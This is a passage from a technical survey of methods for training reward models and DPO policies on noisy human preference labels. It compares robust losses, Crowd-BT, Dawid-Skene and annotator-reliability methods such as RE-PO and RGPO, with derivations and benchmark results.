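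All these methods can also treat a mistake as a legitimate view. Suppose 40% of annotators prefer an answer with the wrong dose of a medicine because it sounds more confident. Their labels look just like those of people who prefer thorough answers. *NUTMEG* would record the wrong dose as that group's true answer and rate its members as competent. The method of Halpern and colleagues could give the mistake its own reward function with a weight of 0.4, and a system that picks policies in proportion to their weights would then recommend the wrong dose to two users in five. To prevent this, developers need evidence from outside the preference labels, such as a pharmacist's answer.

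## Robust losses and how they differ from annotator models

The annotator models described so far require a record of which labels came from the same person. A robust loss limits or corrects the effect of wrong labels using only the labels and the reward model's predictions. The two approaches overlap because Crowd-BT with a single annotator is a robust loss, and two common robust losses approximate or correct it.

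### Crowd-BT with a single annotator

Let $z$ be the score of the answer that the annotator preferred minus the score of the other answer, so that $z$ is negative when the label contradicts the reward model. The ordinary loss for one label is $-\log\sigma(z)$. If we treat the whole crowd as one annotator with quality $\eta$, Crowd-BT's loss is

$$-\log\big[\eta\,\sigma(z) + (1-\eta)\,\sigma(-z)\big]$$

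Let $\varepsilon = 1-\eta$ be the noise rate, the probability that a label is the opposite of the true preference. The formula is then the exact likelihood of labels flipped at random at a fixed rate. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) start from this likelihood in *Provably Robust DPO*. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) point out in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that it becomes Crowd-BT when each annotator has a separate rate.

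The ordinary loss grows without limit as the reward model's scores contradict a label more strongly. In Crowd-BT, with $\eta$ above one half, the expression in brackets can't fall below $1-\eta$, so the loss can't exceed $-\log(1-\eta)$. At a noise rate of 10%, this limit is 2.30. If the reward model scores the rejected response 5 higher than the preferred one, the label adds 5.01 to the ordinary loss and 2.25 to Crowd-BT's.

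*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an early paper on learning rewards from comparisons with deep networks, used a loss of this form. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between short video clips. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make some errors however large the difference in reward is. Half of random answers are right by luck, so the noise rate is 5%. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that Christiano and colleagues didn't explain the choice of 10%, and estimates this probability from data instead.

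### Smoothing and the unbiased correction

Label smoothing treats every label as slightly uncertain. It averages the ordinary losses for the observed label and its reverse:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(z) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-z)$$

Mitchell proposed this version of DPO in 2023 as conservative DPO, or cDPO. It assumes the same random flips as the exact likelihood and needs the noise rate. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derive it from the exact likelihood by moving the logarithm inside the average, which by Jensen's inequality can only increase the loss. When a label contradicts the model's preference by a margin of 5 and the noise rate is 10%, the smoothed loss is 4.51, almost as high as the ordinary DPO loss.

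Smoothing doesn't recover the reward that clean labels would give. Suppose 100 clean labels on one pair would favor answer A by 80 to 20, and noise flips a tenth of each group, which leaves 74 to 26. The clean labels correspond to a reward gap of 1.39. The ordinary loss fits a gap of 1.05 to the noisy labels, and 10% smoothing shrinks it further, to 0.81. Smoothing helps more when a pair has only one label, because the ordinary loss would increase the gap indefinitely, while 10% smoothing stops it at 2.20.

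Ray Chowdhury and colleagues remove the bias by subtracting the loss for the reversed label and rescaling:

$$\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(z) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the ordinary loss on clean labels, so the fitted gap in the example is again 1.39. The exact likelihood gives the same gap. The DPO version, robust DPO (rDPO), assumes a known noise rate below one half. In practice, developers have to tune this rate by cross-validation.

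The guarantee covers policies whose log-probabilities depend on a weighted sum of fixed features, up to normalization, and a starting model that covers those features well. With $m$ parameters and $n$ labels, the shortfall in true reward is at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

Noise therefore multiplies the number of labels needed by about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. The factor is 1.6 at 10% noise, 6.25 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

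The experimental evidence for rDPO is mixed. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 with rDPO, 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with cDPO. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later compared the methods on two standard preference datasets and gave rDPO the true rate of added flips. With 40% of labels flipped, rDPO's win rates were 79.7% and 55.2%, against 79.6% and 55.5% for DPO.

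### How hard one surprising label pulls

The derivative of each loss shows how strongly a label pulls on the score gap. With $p = \sigma(z)$, the probability that the reward model gives to the label, the pulls are

| Loss | Pull on the score gap |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | $1-p$ |
| Smoothing | $1-p-\varepsilon$ |
| Unbiased correction | $1-p+\dfrac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$ |
| Crowd-BT, one annotator | $\dfrac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon}\,(1-p)$ |

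Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, derive the last formula for a version of DPO in which the noise rate can vary from one comparison to the next. At a noise rate of 10%, the formulas give these values:

| Loss | Contradicts by 5 | Contradicts by 1 | Agrees by 1 | Agrees by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Smoothing | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.17 | −0.09 |
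| Unbiased correction | 1.12 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Crowd-BT, one annotator | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.01 |

Only the Crowd-BT likelihood gives little weight to the label that contradicts the reward model by 5. If the current scores are right, Bayes' rule gives that label a 5.7% chance of being a correct report. The label's pull is this probability minus the 0.7% that the reward model assigned to the label. Smoothing instead subtracts 0.1 from every label's pull. The pull turns negative when the reward model strongly agrees with the label, which stops the gap from growing past 2.20.

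The unbiased correction makes the surprising label pull harder than it does under the ordinary loss. The formula does not depend on whether a label is right, so it adds 0.125 to the pull of every label. In the example with 74 labels for A and 26 against, A has a surplus of 48 labels, so the additions give A a net gain of 48 × 0.125 = 6. This exactly replaces the six votes that A lost to noise. The correction is right for the pair as a whole, although it makes each wrong label more influential.

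Most pairs in reward modeling have only one label, and when that label is wrong, the correction strengthens the mistake. The magnitude of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap also never falls below 0.125, so the loss keeps decreasing as the gap grows. A network flexible enough to memorize its data can therefore keep widening the gap on every pair, including the mislabeled ones. This may partly explain why rDPO did no better than DPO in the later comparison.

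### Symmetric and bounded losses

Some losses are robust without using the noise rate. Nishimori and colleagues use losses $\ell$ that satisfy the symmetric condition

$$\ell(z) + \ell(-z) = K$$

for some constant $K$. One example is the sigmoid loss, $\ell(z) = \sigma(-z)$, for which $K = 1$. If random noise flips labels at a rate $\varepsilon$, the expected loss on a label becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon K$$

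The noise scales the loss down and adds a constant, but doesn't change where its minimum is as long as the noise rate $\varepsilon$ is below one half. SymPO therefore doesn't require an estimate of $\varepsilon$.

Its guarantee requires unlimited data, a true reward that is higher for whichever answer people prefer more often, and label flips that don't depend on the content of the pair. The learned reward then ranks all answers correctly, and a policy trained on it earns more true reward than the starting model. However, the method doesn't recover the size of the reward differences. Training increases the reward gap indefinitely whether 51% or 99% of people share a preference, although the KL penalty should let the policy move further in the 99% case.

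Nishimori and colleagues extend the result to one-sided errors, such as an annotator who favors GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality. They swap the two answers at random, which evens out the error rates but doesn't hide which answer came from GPT-4. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in half the pairs, where annotators always prefer it, and worse in the other half, where they still prefer it 40% of the time. A reward that always favors GPT-4 is wrong on 50% of pairs but contradicts only 30% of the labels. A reward that is right on 60% of each half is more accurate, yet it contradicts 44% of the labels. A perfect reward would contradict only 20%, fewer than either, so the problem arises when the reward model can't judge quality well.

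On two preference datasets, the sigmoid loss reached win rates of 82.1% and 60.7% at 40% added noise, about 3 and 5 percentage points above DPO. But it was also ahead by 1 and 3 points with no added noise, so either the original labels were already noisy or part of the advantage is unrelated to noise. The loss from *ROPO* (2024), a weighted mixture of the ordinary and sigmoid losses, came between the two at 40% noise.

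Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, ask for a stronger property, which statisticians call redescending: as the contradiction grows, a flipped label's influence on the learned parameters should fall to zero. The loss of their method, Hölder-DPO, is

$$-(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(z)^{\gamma} + \gamma\,\sigma(z)^{1+\gamma}$$

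where $\gamma$ controls how quickly the influence fades. They prove that Hölder-DPO has this property and that five earlier losses, including DPO, cDPO and rDPO, don't. The one-annotator Crowd-BT likelihood and the sigmoid loss weren't among the five, and their pulls also fall to zero. At the default setting of $\gamma=2$, the Hölder loss even satisfies the symmetric condition, since the losses for a label and its reverse always add up to −1.

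Hölder-DPO assumes that fewer than half the labels are flipped and that the true reward gives almost no probability to the flipped ones. The second assumption is reasonable for misclicks on easy pairs. On a pair with a true reward gap of 1, however, a flipped label has a probability of 27%, which gives little basis for treating it as an error.

Hölder-DPO doesn't need to know the noise rate in advance and can estimate it after training. Its estimates were nearly perfect on a curated dialogue dataset with added flips. On film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, it estimated 24% at the default setting and 41% at $\gamma=6$. On the original HH-RLHF dialogue data, it estimated that about 25% of labels were wrong, while Cleanlab flagged 39%. Many of the flagged comparisons involved harmful requests where both answers gave information that the model should have withheld, so neither was clearly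 right. Removing the flagged comparisons raised the win rate of every method tested, and ordinary DPO trained on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO trained on the original data.

### A correction for each comparison

Instead of changing the loss for all labels in the same way, a method can estimate a separate correction for each comparison. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a term $\delta_i$ to the score gap of comparison $i$. Their method, R3M, minimizes

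$$-\log\sigma(z_i + \delta_i) + \lambda\,|\delta_i|$$

The penalty keeps $\delta_i$ at zero unless a correction improves the fit enough. For a fixed reward model, the best value is

$$\delta_i = \max\Big\{\log\big(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}-1\big) - z_i,\; 0\Big\}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the correction exactly cancels any contradiction. For example, a label that contradicts the reward model by 5 gets $\delta_i = 5$, which gives the two options equal probability and reduces the label's pull from 0.99 to 0.5. In general, R3M limits every label's pull to $\lambda$ but, unlike the redescending losses, never reduces the pull of an extreme contradiction to zero.

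R3M doesn't need a noise rate, but the user has to choose $\lambda$. Even when the errors are arbitrary or malicious, the method is guaranteed to recover the reward if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset, so that their share shrinks toward zero. A constant 10% error rate doesn't meet this condition.

The theorem also sets $\lambda$ to $1/n$ in a loss averaged over $n$ labels. At that value, any correction increases the penalty more than it improves the fit, so every $\delta_i$ is zero and R3M reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. As stated, the theorem shows that a vanishing share of bad labels does little harm even without corrections. The better evidence for R3M comes from simulated robot tasks, where it outperformed the standard method under three kinds of noise, including one that imitated short-sighted annotators who give too much weight to the end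 of a clip.

Luo and colleagues replace $\eta$ with a separate reliability weight $w_i$ for each comparison, which amounts to Crowd-BT with as many annotators as labels. Without a penalty, the model could fit every contradictory label by setting its $w_i$ to 0. Their method, RW-DPO, therefore starts all weights at 1 and penalizes deviations from 1. Labels that agree with the policy or contradict it mildly keep a weight of 1. A stronger contradiction lowers the weight, and if the weight falls far enough, the method sets it to 0 and trains on the reversed label.

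RW-DPO doesn't need the noise rate, and its guarantee holds when a fixed share of labels are flipped. But it requires a reward that is linear in known features, a starting fit that points in the right direction, and true score gaps that grow faster than $\log n$.

The last condition reflects how little a single label can show. Luo and colleagues prove that even if we knew the true gap $d$, and flipped and unflipped labels were equally likely, the best possible guess about whether one label was flipped would be wrong with probability

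$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

This is 27% at a gap of 1, 5% at a gap of 3 and 0.7% at a gap of 5. Their sufficient condition for finding every flip in a dataset the size of HH-RLHF (161,000 training pairs) would require a gap of about 12 in every pair, which is impossible for pairs of answers that are hard to choose between.

FA-DPO, a method from Xu and colleagues, predicts the probability that a label is flipped instead of fitting a free parameter for each label. The prediction uses the lengths of the answers, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the gap between the implicit rewards. The method can therefore model noise that depends on the content, and it learns the noise rate during training. It is consistent only if the flip predictions are accurate.

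A label can also be useless without being wrong. *PLC-DPO* (2026) adds a category for pairs that carry no information about preference, such as two answers of equal quality. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) assigns weights to individual tokens because a rejected answer may contain correct reasoning and a preferred one may contain a mistake.

### When the surprising label is right

The losses that protect best against wrong labels do so by giving little weight to labels that strongly contradict the reward model's current predictions. Suppose the reward model has learned to favor confident answers and scores a wrong answer 5 points above the correct one, but a careful annotator prefers the correct one. Under the ordinary loss, the gradient from that label with respect to the reward gap has magnitude 0.99. Matching it would take about 20 such labels under the Crowd-BT likelihood with 10%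 noise, about 150 under the sigmoid loss, and over 3,700 under the Hölder loss at its default setting.

Enough additional labels can, in principle, solve this problem. Ten independent labels that all contradict a reward difference of 5 add 22.5 to the Crowd-BT loss. If the reward model reversed the sign of that difference, they would add only 1.1. The likelihood is therefore much higher under the corrected reward, but gradient descent follows the local slope, which is nearly zero where training starts.

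Reversing labels is riskier, because the method may flip an annotator's correct label and reinforce the model's mistake. As in Crowd-BT, the result depends on the starting point. Luo and colleagues start with an ordinary DPO fit, which determines which labels the method treats as reliable.

Xu and colleagues rely on neural networks' tendency to learn general patterns before memorizing noisy examples. They first train the flip predictor using what the language model has learned early in training, then alternate between updating the predictor and the model. This works well if the early pattern is correct. But if the model first learns that longer answers win, correct preferences for shorter answers look like noise.

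### How much noise an ordinary loss can tolerate

A robust loss may be unnecessary if the two kinds of answer are easy to tell apart. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies DPO and two related methods without correction for noise. Its theory covers a limited number of training steps, as in ordinary fine-tuning, and its measure of error is how often the trained model puts a new pair in the wrong order.

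They model the network's internal representations of the examples as two clusters, one for each direction of preference. Let $c$ measure how tightly the points in each cluster lie together. If the clusters are far enough apart, the error rate stays close to zero for random flips up to a rate of

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+c}{c}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons. With enough data, an ordinary loss can thus tolerate almost any noise rate below one half. For loosely grouped or poorly separated clusters, the number of comparisons has to grow at least roughly as $1/\big(c^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$. The factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ also appears in the guarantee for rDPO, so correcting the loss doesn't remove the need for more labels.

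Im and Li tested this on sets of statements that do or don't express a given trait. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average representations of the two groups were 18.3 units apart for a willingness to make "acausal trades", a kind of bargain between agents who can't interact, but only 5.1 units apart for a desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy held up at higher noise rates on the first trait than on the second, as the theory predicts. Im and Li suggest measuring this separation before training and using a robust method when it is small.

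Their results concern the order of two answers. Noise can shrink the estimated gap between them without changing its sign, as in the example with 74 and 26 labels, and the smaller gap also affects a policy trained under a KL penalty. The theory assumes random flips, or uncertainty that depends on the true reward, so it does not cover errors that annotators share.

### What annotator identity adds

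*RE-PO* lists varying expertise and low-effort or adversarial feedback among the reasons some labels are less reliable than others. A model that uses annotator identities can account for these differences, whereas a loss with one noise rate treats all annotators as equally reliable.

Suppose an annotator either reports the true preference every time or reverses it every time, and we know the true reward gap is 1 in every pair. The best guess about which kind of annotator this is will be wrong 27% of the time with one label, but only 1.5% of the time with 20 labels from the same person, because evidence about the person accumulates even though each comparison is as ambiguous as before.

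Knowing each person's noise rate also makes the labels more informative. On close pairs, the information in a label about the score gap is proportional to $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise rate. If half the labels come from people with 5% noise and half from people with 45%, using the average rate of 25% for everyone gives a factor of 0.25. Using each person's own rate gives an average factor of 0.41, which is equivalent to having 64% more labels.

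The difference is largest when some annotators reverse their answers. If half the labels have 10% noise and the other half have 90%, a single pooled rate makes the factor 0, while a model that uses both rates can reverse the labels in the second half and raise it to 0.64. RW-DPO and FA-DPO can also reverse labels, but based only on each comparison's content and the model's current predictions.

Knowing who gave each label also reduces the risk of dismissing a surprising label that is correct. At a contradiction of 5, a label from an annotator with 1% noise has a pull of 0.39 under Crowd-BT, compared with 0.01 for an annotator with 30% noise. An annotator with a good record on other comparisons can therefore correct the reward model much faster than they could under a pooled noise rate of 10%.

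These calculations use known noise rates. In practice, estimates from 20 labels per person would be rough, and an expert who often corrects the reward model can look unreliable. A single rate per person also misses the differences between easy and hard comparisons that FA-DPO is designed to capture. The two approaches could be combined by letting the flip probability in Xu and colleagues' formula depend on both the annotator and the content of the pair.

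## Annotator models in language-model training

Crowd-BT and the models that followed it mostly rank a fixed list of documents, faces or countries. Hosseini and colleagues point out that in policy training, the scores come from a learned function, and the policy then produces new outputs that score well on it. Two methods use annotator models in language-model training. RE-PO puts Crowd-BT inside the DPO loss and updates the annotator reliabilities while the policy trains. RGPO runs Dawid-Skene on the labels, then trains on the inferred preferences.

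### Crowd-BT inside the DPO loss

*RE-PO* keeps Crowd-BT's assumption that annotator $k$ reports the true preference with probability $\eta_k$. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy currently gives to the observed label on comparison $i$. In the DPO version, RE-DPO, this is $\sigma(z_i)$, where $z_i$ is the DPO score of the preferred answer minus that of the other. For each label in a batch, the method computes the posterior probability that the label is correct:

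$$w_i = \frac{p_i\,\eta_k}{p_i\,\eta_k + (1-p_i)(1-\eta_k)}$$

The log-odds of $w_i$ are $z_i$ plus the log-odds of $\eta_k$. With a reliability of 0.9, $w_i$ is 0.9 if the policy gives the label a probability of 50%, 0.5 if it gives 10%, and 0.08 if it gives 1%.

The policy then takes a training step on the weighted loss

$$-w_i\log p_i - (1-w_i)\log(1-p_i)$$

with $w_i$ held fixed. This is label smoothing with a different amount for each label. It pulls on the score gap with a strength of $w_i - p_i$, which is exactly the pull of the Crowd-BT likelihood. Since RE-PO recomputes $w_i$ for every batch, RE-DPO amounts to gradient training on the Crowd-BT likelihood with DPO's scores.

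*RE-PO* states that a $w_i$ near 0 reverses the direction of training, so that the policy moves toward the true preference. The formulas don't support this for an annotator whose reliability is above one half. For such an annotator, $w_i$ is always larger than $p_i$, so training still moves the policy toward the observed label, though only very weakly if the label is suspicious.

The exact M-step would set $\eta_k$ to the average $w_i$ over all of the annotator's labels. That would mean going through the whole dataset after every step, so RE-PO keeps a running average:

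$$\eta_k \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\eta_k + \alpha\,\bar{w}_k$$

Here $\bar{w}_k$ is the average $w_i$ over the annotator's labels in the current batch, and $\alpha$ is 0.1 in the main experiments. An annotator with $\eta_k = 0.9$ whose only label in the batch has $w_i = 0.5$ drops to 0.86. A label on which the policy is undecided has $w_i = \eta_k$ and leaves $\eta_k$ unchanged. Once the policy is confident about most pairs, the running average is about as noisy as a plain average of 19 labels if each batch contains one label from the annotator. Annotators in MultiPref gave about 184 labels each, so most of their labels go unused.

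At the start of DPO, the policy is identical to the starting model, so every score is zero and every $p_i$ is one half. All annotators start with the same reliability, so the majority of labels determines the direction of the first update, as with the zero initialization that Hosseini and colleagues rely on. With a starting reliability of 0.9, each label initially has a gradient weight of 0.4, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. If the starting reliability were 0.5, the weight would be zero and the policy would never learn.

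*RE-PO* relies on instruction-tuned starting models, which already have sensible preferences, to keep the early posteriors from going wrong. In the DPO version, those preferences can't help at first because DPO measures every score relative to the starting model.

### A theorem for a policy that is already right

*RE-PO* proves that the reliability estimates converge to the true values if the policy is perfectly calibrated. This means that the policy gives every label the probability $p^*$ with which an error-free annotator would have chosen the same answer. With unlimited data, one update of annotator $k$'s reliability is then

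$$T_k(\eta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p^*\eta}{p^*\eta + (1-p^*)(1-\eta)}\right]$$

where the average runs over the labels that this annotator gives. Repeating the update leads to the true reliability from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1, unless all the annotator's comparisons are toss-ups.

The proof looks at the annotator's expected log-likelihood, whose slope at $\eta$ is

$$\frac{T_k(\eta)-\eta}{\eta(1-\eta)}$$

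If the update raises $\eta$, the slope of the log-likelihood is positive, so each update moves uphill. The log-likelihood has only one peak because it is strictly concave. That peak must be at the true reliability, because the posteriors there average to the same value and the update leaves it unchanged.

Calibration is a very strong assumption, because a policy that matches $p^*$ has nothing more to learn from the labels, and only one number per annotator is still unknown. The theorem doesn't show that training the policy and the reliabilities together leads to $p^*$. If the policy reversed every preference, the same updates would converge to $1-\eta_k$.

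A simulation supports the method when labeling errors are random flips, the only kind of error the method allows for. *RE-PO* took GPT-4o's labels as the truth, made a copy of the dataset for each simulated annotator, flipped labels at random in the copies and trained a model with half a billion parameters. The estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones, both with a single annotator and with a clean and a noisy annotator together.

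For MultiPref's real annotators, the reliability estimates depended on their starting value, although the theorem implies they shouldn't. Most of the 227 estimates were near 1, and the main peak moved closer to 1 as the starting value rose from 0.80 to 0.99. One possible reason is that a policy trained on the labels comes to fit them, which raises $w_i$ for good and bad labels alike. A tail of low estimates appeared at every starting value, so the method may be better at finding the worst annotators than at measuring how reliable the others are.

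### One virtual annotator against the robust losses

The main comparison between RE-PO and robust losses uses AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions. A language model judges each answer against one from an earlier GPT-4 model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. *RE-PO* reports these length-controlled rates:

| Training method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
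|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 29.7% | 21.1% |
| DPO | 40.8% | 28.5% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 41.3% | 29.7% |
| Robust DPO (rDPO) | 37.3% | 28.1% |
| Hölder-DPO | 39.3% | 30.1% |
| RE-DPO | 44.1% | 35.5% |

RE-DPO ranks first on both models, but none of its lead can come from distinguishing between annotators, because the training data don't record who gave each label. *RE-PO* therefore treats all labels as coming from one virtual annotator. This is almost literally true for Llama, whose dataset was labeled by the reward model ArmoRM and is named after it.

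With one annotator, RE-DPO is itself a robust loss. It is the exact likelihood for random label flips that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues started from, except that it learns the noise rate during training. The table therefore compares it with three other robust losses. The results suggest that giving surprising labels little weight worked better here than rDPO's correction, which increases their influence. However, Hölder-DPO also gives surprising labels little weight, and it did worse than ordinary DPO on Llama.

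*RE-PO* made the same comparison for IPO, SimPO and CPO, three relatives of DPO. RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate for all four losses on both Llama and Mistral. Plain label smoothing did better than RE-PO in two of the eight cases, with win rates of 48.1% versus 46.9% for SimPO on Llama and 28.5% versus 27.6% for CPO on Mistral.

RE-PO raises IPO's win rate on Llama from 43.6% to 48.3%, but this gain is hard to interpret because it mixes the effect of modeling noise with the effect of changing the loss. IPO uses a squared loss, $(h - 1/2\beta)^2$, to pull the gap $h$ between the two answers' log-ratios toward a fixed target. RE-PO converts any loss to a probability by subtracting the loss for the observed label from the loss for the reversed one and applying the logistic function. For IPO this gives $\sigma(2h/\beta)$, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with no target, so the RE-PO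 version of IPO is RE-DPO on a different scale.

### Sensitivity to the starting values

The large gain on Mistral depends on the settings. *RE-PO* varied the starting reliability with everything else unchanged:

| Starting reliability | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 31.4% | 32.0% |
| 0.75 | 31.1% | 33.3% |
| 0.9 | 35.5% | 33.0% |
| 0.99 | 30.9% | 31.7% |
| Ordinary DPO, for comparison | 28.5% | 28.6% |

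RE-DPO beats DPO in every row. Its lead over Hölder-DPO is 5.4 percentage points with the starting value of 0.9 used in the main experiments, but about one point with any other starting value. The raw win rates do not peak at 0.9, so some of the 35.5% result is probably due to luck.

Changing how fast the reliability adapts has a similar effect. At $\alpha = 0.001$ it adapts so slowly that the noise rate should stay fairly close to 10%, much as in a robust loss with a fixed rate. This setting scored 30.9% on the length-controlled measure and had a raw win rate of 27.8%, slightly below DPO's. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the length-controlled score was 33.4% and the raw win rate was 34.8%. Learning the noise rate seems to help, even when there is only one rate to learn.

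### MultiPref's 227 annotators

MultiPref records who gave each label, so RE-DPO could learn a separate reliability for each of the dataset's 227 annotators. The length-controlled win rate rose from 36.7% with DPO to 41.1% with RE-DPO for Llama, and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral.

*RE-PO* compares RE-DPO only with ordinary DPO on this dataset, so a gain may come from the shape of the loss rather than from the annotator identities. Comparing RE-DPO with a third run, in which all 227 annotators share a single reliability, would isolate the effect of estimating each annotator's reliability separately.

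On Llama, RE-DPO gained 4.4 points over DPO with 227 annotators and 3.3 points with one virtual annotator. On Mistral, it gained 3.0 points with 227 annotators and 7.0 with one. The comparison is indirect, and the datasets differ in other ways too, but nothing in these results suggests that annotator identities account for most of the benefit.

### Dawid-Skene before training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* introduced RGPO in July 2026. RGPO estimates annotator reliability separately from training the language model. It needs several labels per pair. MultiPref has four, and RGPO converts each to a vote for answer A, answer B or a tie. EM then jointly fits a three-by-three confusion matrix for each annotator and the overall frequencies of the three true labels. RGPO trains on the most probable label for each pair and drops pairs where that label is a tie.

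The model can infer a tie even if most annotators picked a side, because it learns how often people pick a side when the answers are equal. Suppose that on true ties annotators choose A 35% of the time, B 35% and a tie 30%. When one answer is better, they choose it 75% of the time, the other answer 10% and a tie 15%. If a pair gets two votes for A, one for B and one for a tie, a simple count favors A. But if the three true labels are equally common, the model gives a tie a probability of 57% and A 38%.

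An annotator's reliability is the average of the three diagonal entries of the confusion matrix, so someone who ignores the answers scores one third. The average on MultiPref was 0.646. RE-PO scored most of the same annotators near 1, but the two scales aren't comparable. Dawid-Skene counts every departure from the inferred label as an error, while Crowd-BT attributes some to how close the answers are. A confusion matrix takes no account of difficulty, so the claim in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that annotators with many ambiguous pairs aren't penalized is doubtful.

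The reliabilities then help to weight each pair in the DPO loss. RGPO leaves out votes for a tie and computes the share $P$ of the remaining reliability that stands behind one of the answers. Its measure of agreement is

$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The weight of the pair is $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(s/\lambda)+1\big)$, with $\lambda = 1$ by default.

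By this formula, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a 3–1 vote among equally reliable annotators gets 0.59, and an even split gets 0.50. If the three who agree have reliabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 and the dissenter has 0.5, the weight of the 3–1 vote rises only to 0.64, so reliability has little influence at this stage. A unanimous pair also gets the full 0.88 however unreliable its four annotators are, because the formula uses only their relative reliabilities.

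### RGPO's results

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* reports these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, without and with RGPO. Before training, Llama-3-8B scored 30.3% and Qwen2.5-7B 49.1%.

| Training data and loss | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6% → 38.3% | 50.8% → 52.0% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5% → 63.3% | 73.1% → 80.1% |
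| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0% → 42.9% | 54.6% → 55.8% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8% → 31.8% | 44.3% → 46.4% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6% → 40.3% | 31.0% → 38.5% |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7% → 38.8% | 47.6% → 48.2% |

RGPO raised the rate in all 12 cases, by a median of 2.4 points. Results were less consistent on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries, where RGPO slightly lowered the win rate in two of the 12 cases.

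On both of these measures, the biggest gains came where training without RGPO had gone badly. SimPO on HelpSteer2 left both models worse than before training. RGPO reversed much of this decline, but even with RGPO, Qwen's length-controlled win rate after training on HelpSteer2 stayed below the starting model's 49.1% with all three losses.

An ablation with DPO, Llama and MultiPref separates the two parts of the method:

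| Version | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Inferred labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both (RGPO) | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain comes from the labels that Dawid-Skene infers. The weights add a little, and only when they are mild. Using $s$ itself as the weight, which gives an even split a weight of 0 and a 3–1 vote a weight of about 0.19, lowered the win rate to 35.5%, the same as DPO's.

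### Better labels or fewer pairs

The inferred labels change the winner of some pairs and remove many others from the training set. On MultiPref, 12% of pairs are ties under a simple vote and 29% are ties under RGPO's Dawid-Skene model. DPO and RGPO both drop ties, so DPO trains on 9,177 pairs and RGPO on 7,424, which is 19% fewer. On HelpSteer2, the share of ties rises from 12% to 32%. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* reports that RGPO shortened training on MultiPref by 19% per epoch and attributes this to the method's focus on high-quality signals, but the smaller number of pairs is enough to explain the reduction.

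Removing pairs on which annotators disagree might improve training even when no one knows which annotators are reliable. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* tests a version of this idea by removing the MultiPref labels that annotators marked as unsure or as random guesses. This raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 35.6% to 36.1% and its Arena-Hard score from 43.7% to 45.2%. RGPO reached 38.3% and 46.6%, so the filter achieved about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard.

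The filter also discarded much less data than RGPO. It removed 1,712 of 41,844 labels, or 4%, and a pair that loses one of its four labels can usually stay in the training set. A better-matched control would drop as many pairs as RGPO without using annotator identities, starting with the pairs where the vote was closest, and keep the majority's answer for the rest.

Evidence from another setting suggests that selecting pairs can have a large effect without any model of annotators. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small language model on a portion of the human labels in HH-RLHF and used it to label the remaining pairs. They then trained larger models only on the pairs for which the small model predicted the largest difference between the answers. Results improved as they kept fewer pairs, and training on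 the most confident 30% worked better than training on the human labels for all the pairs the small model had labeled.

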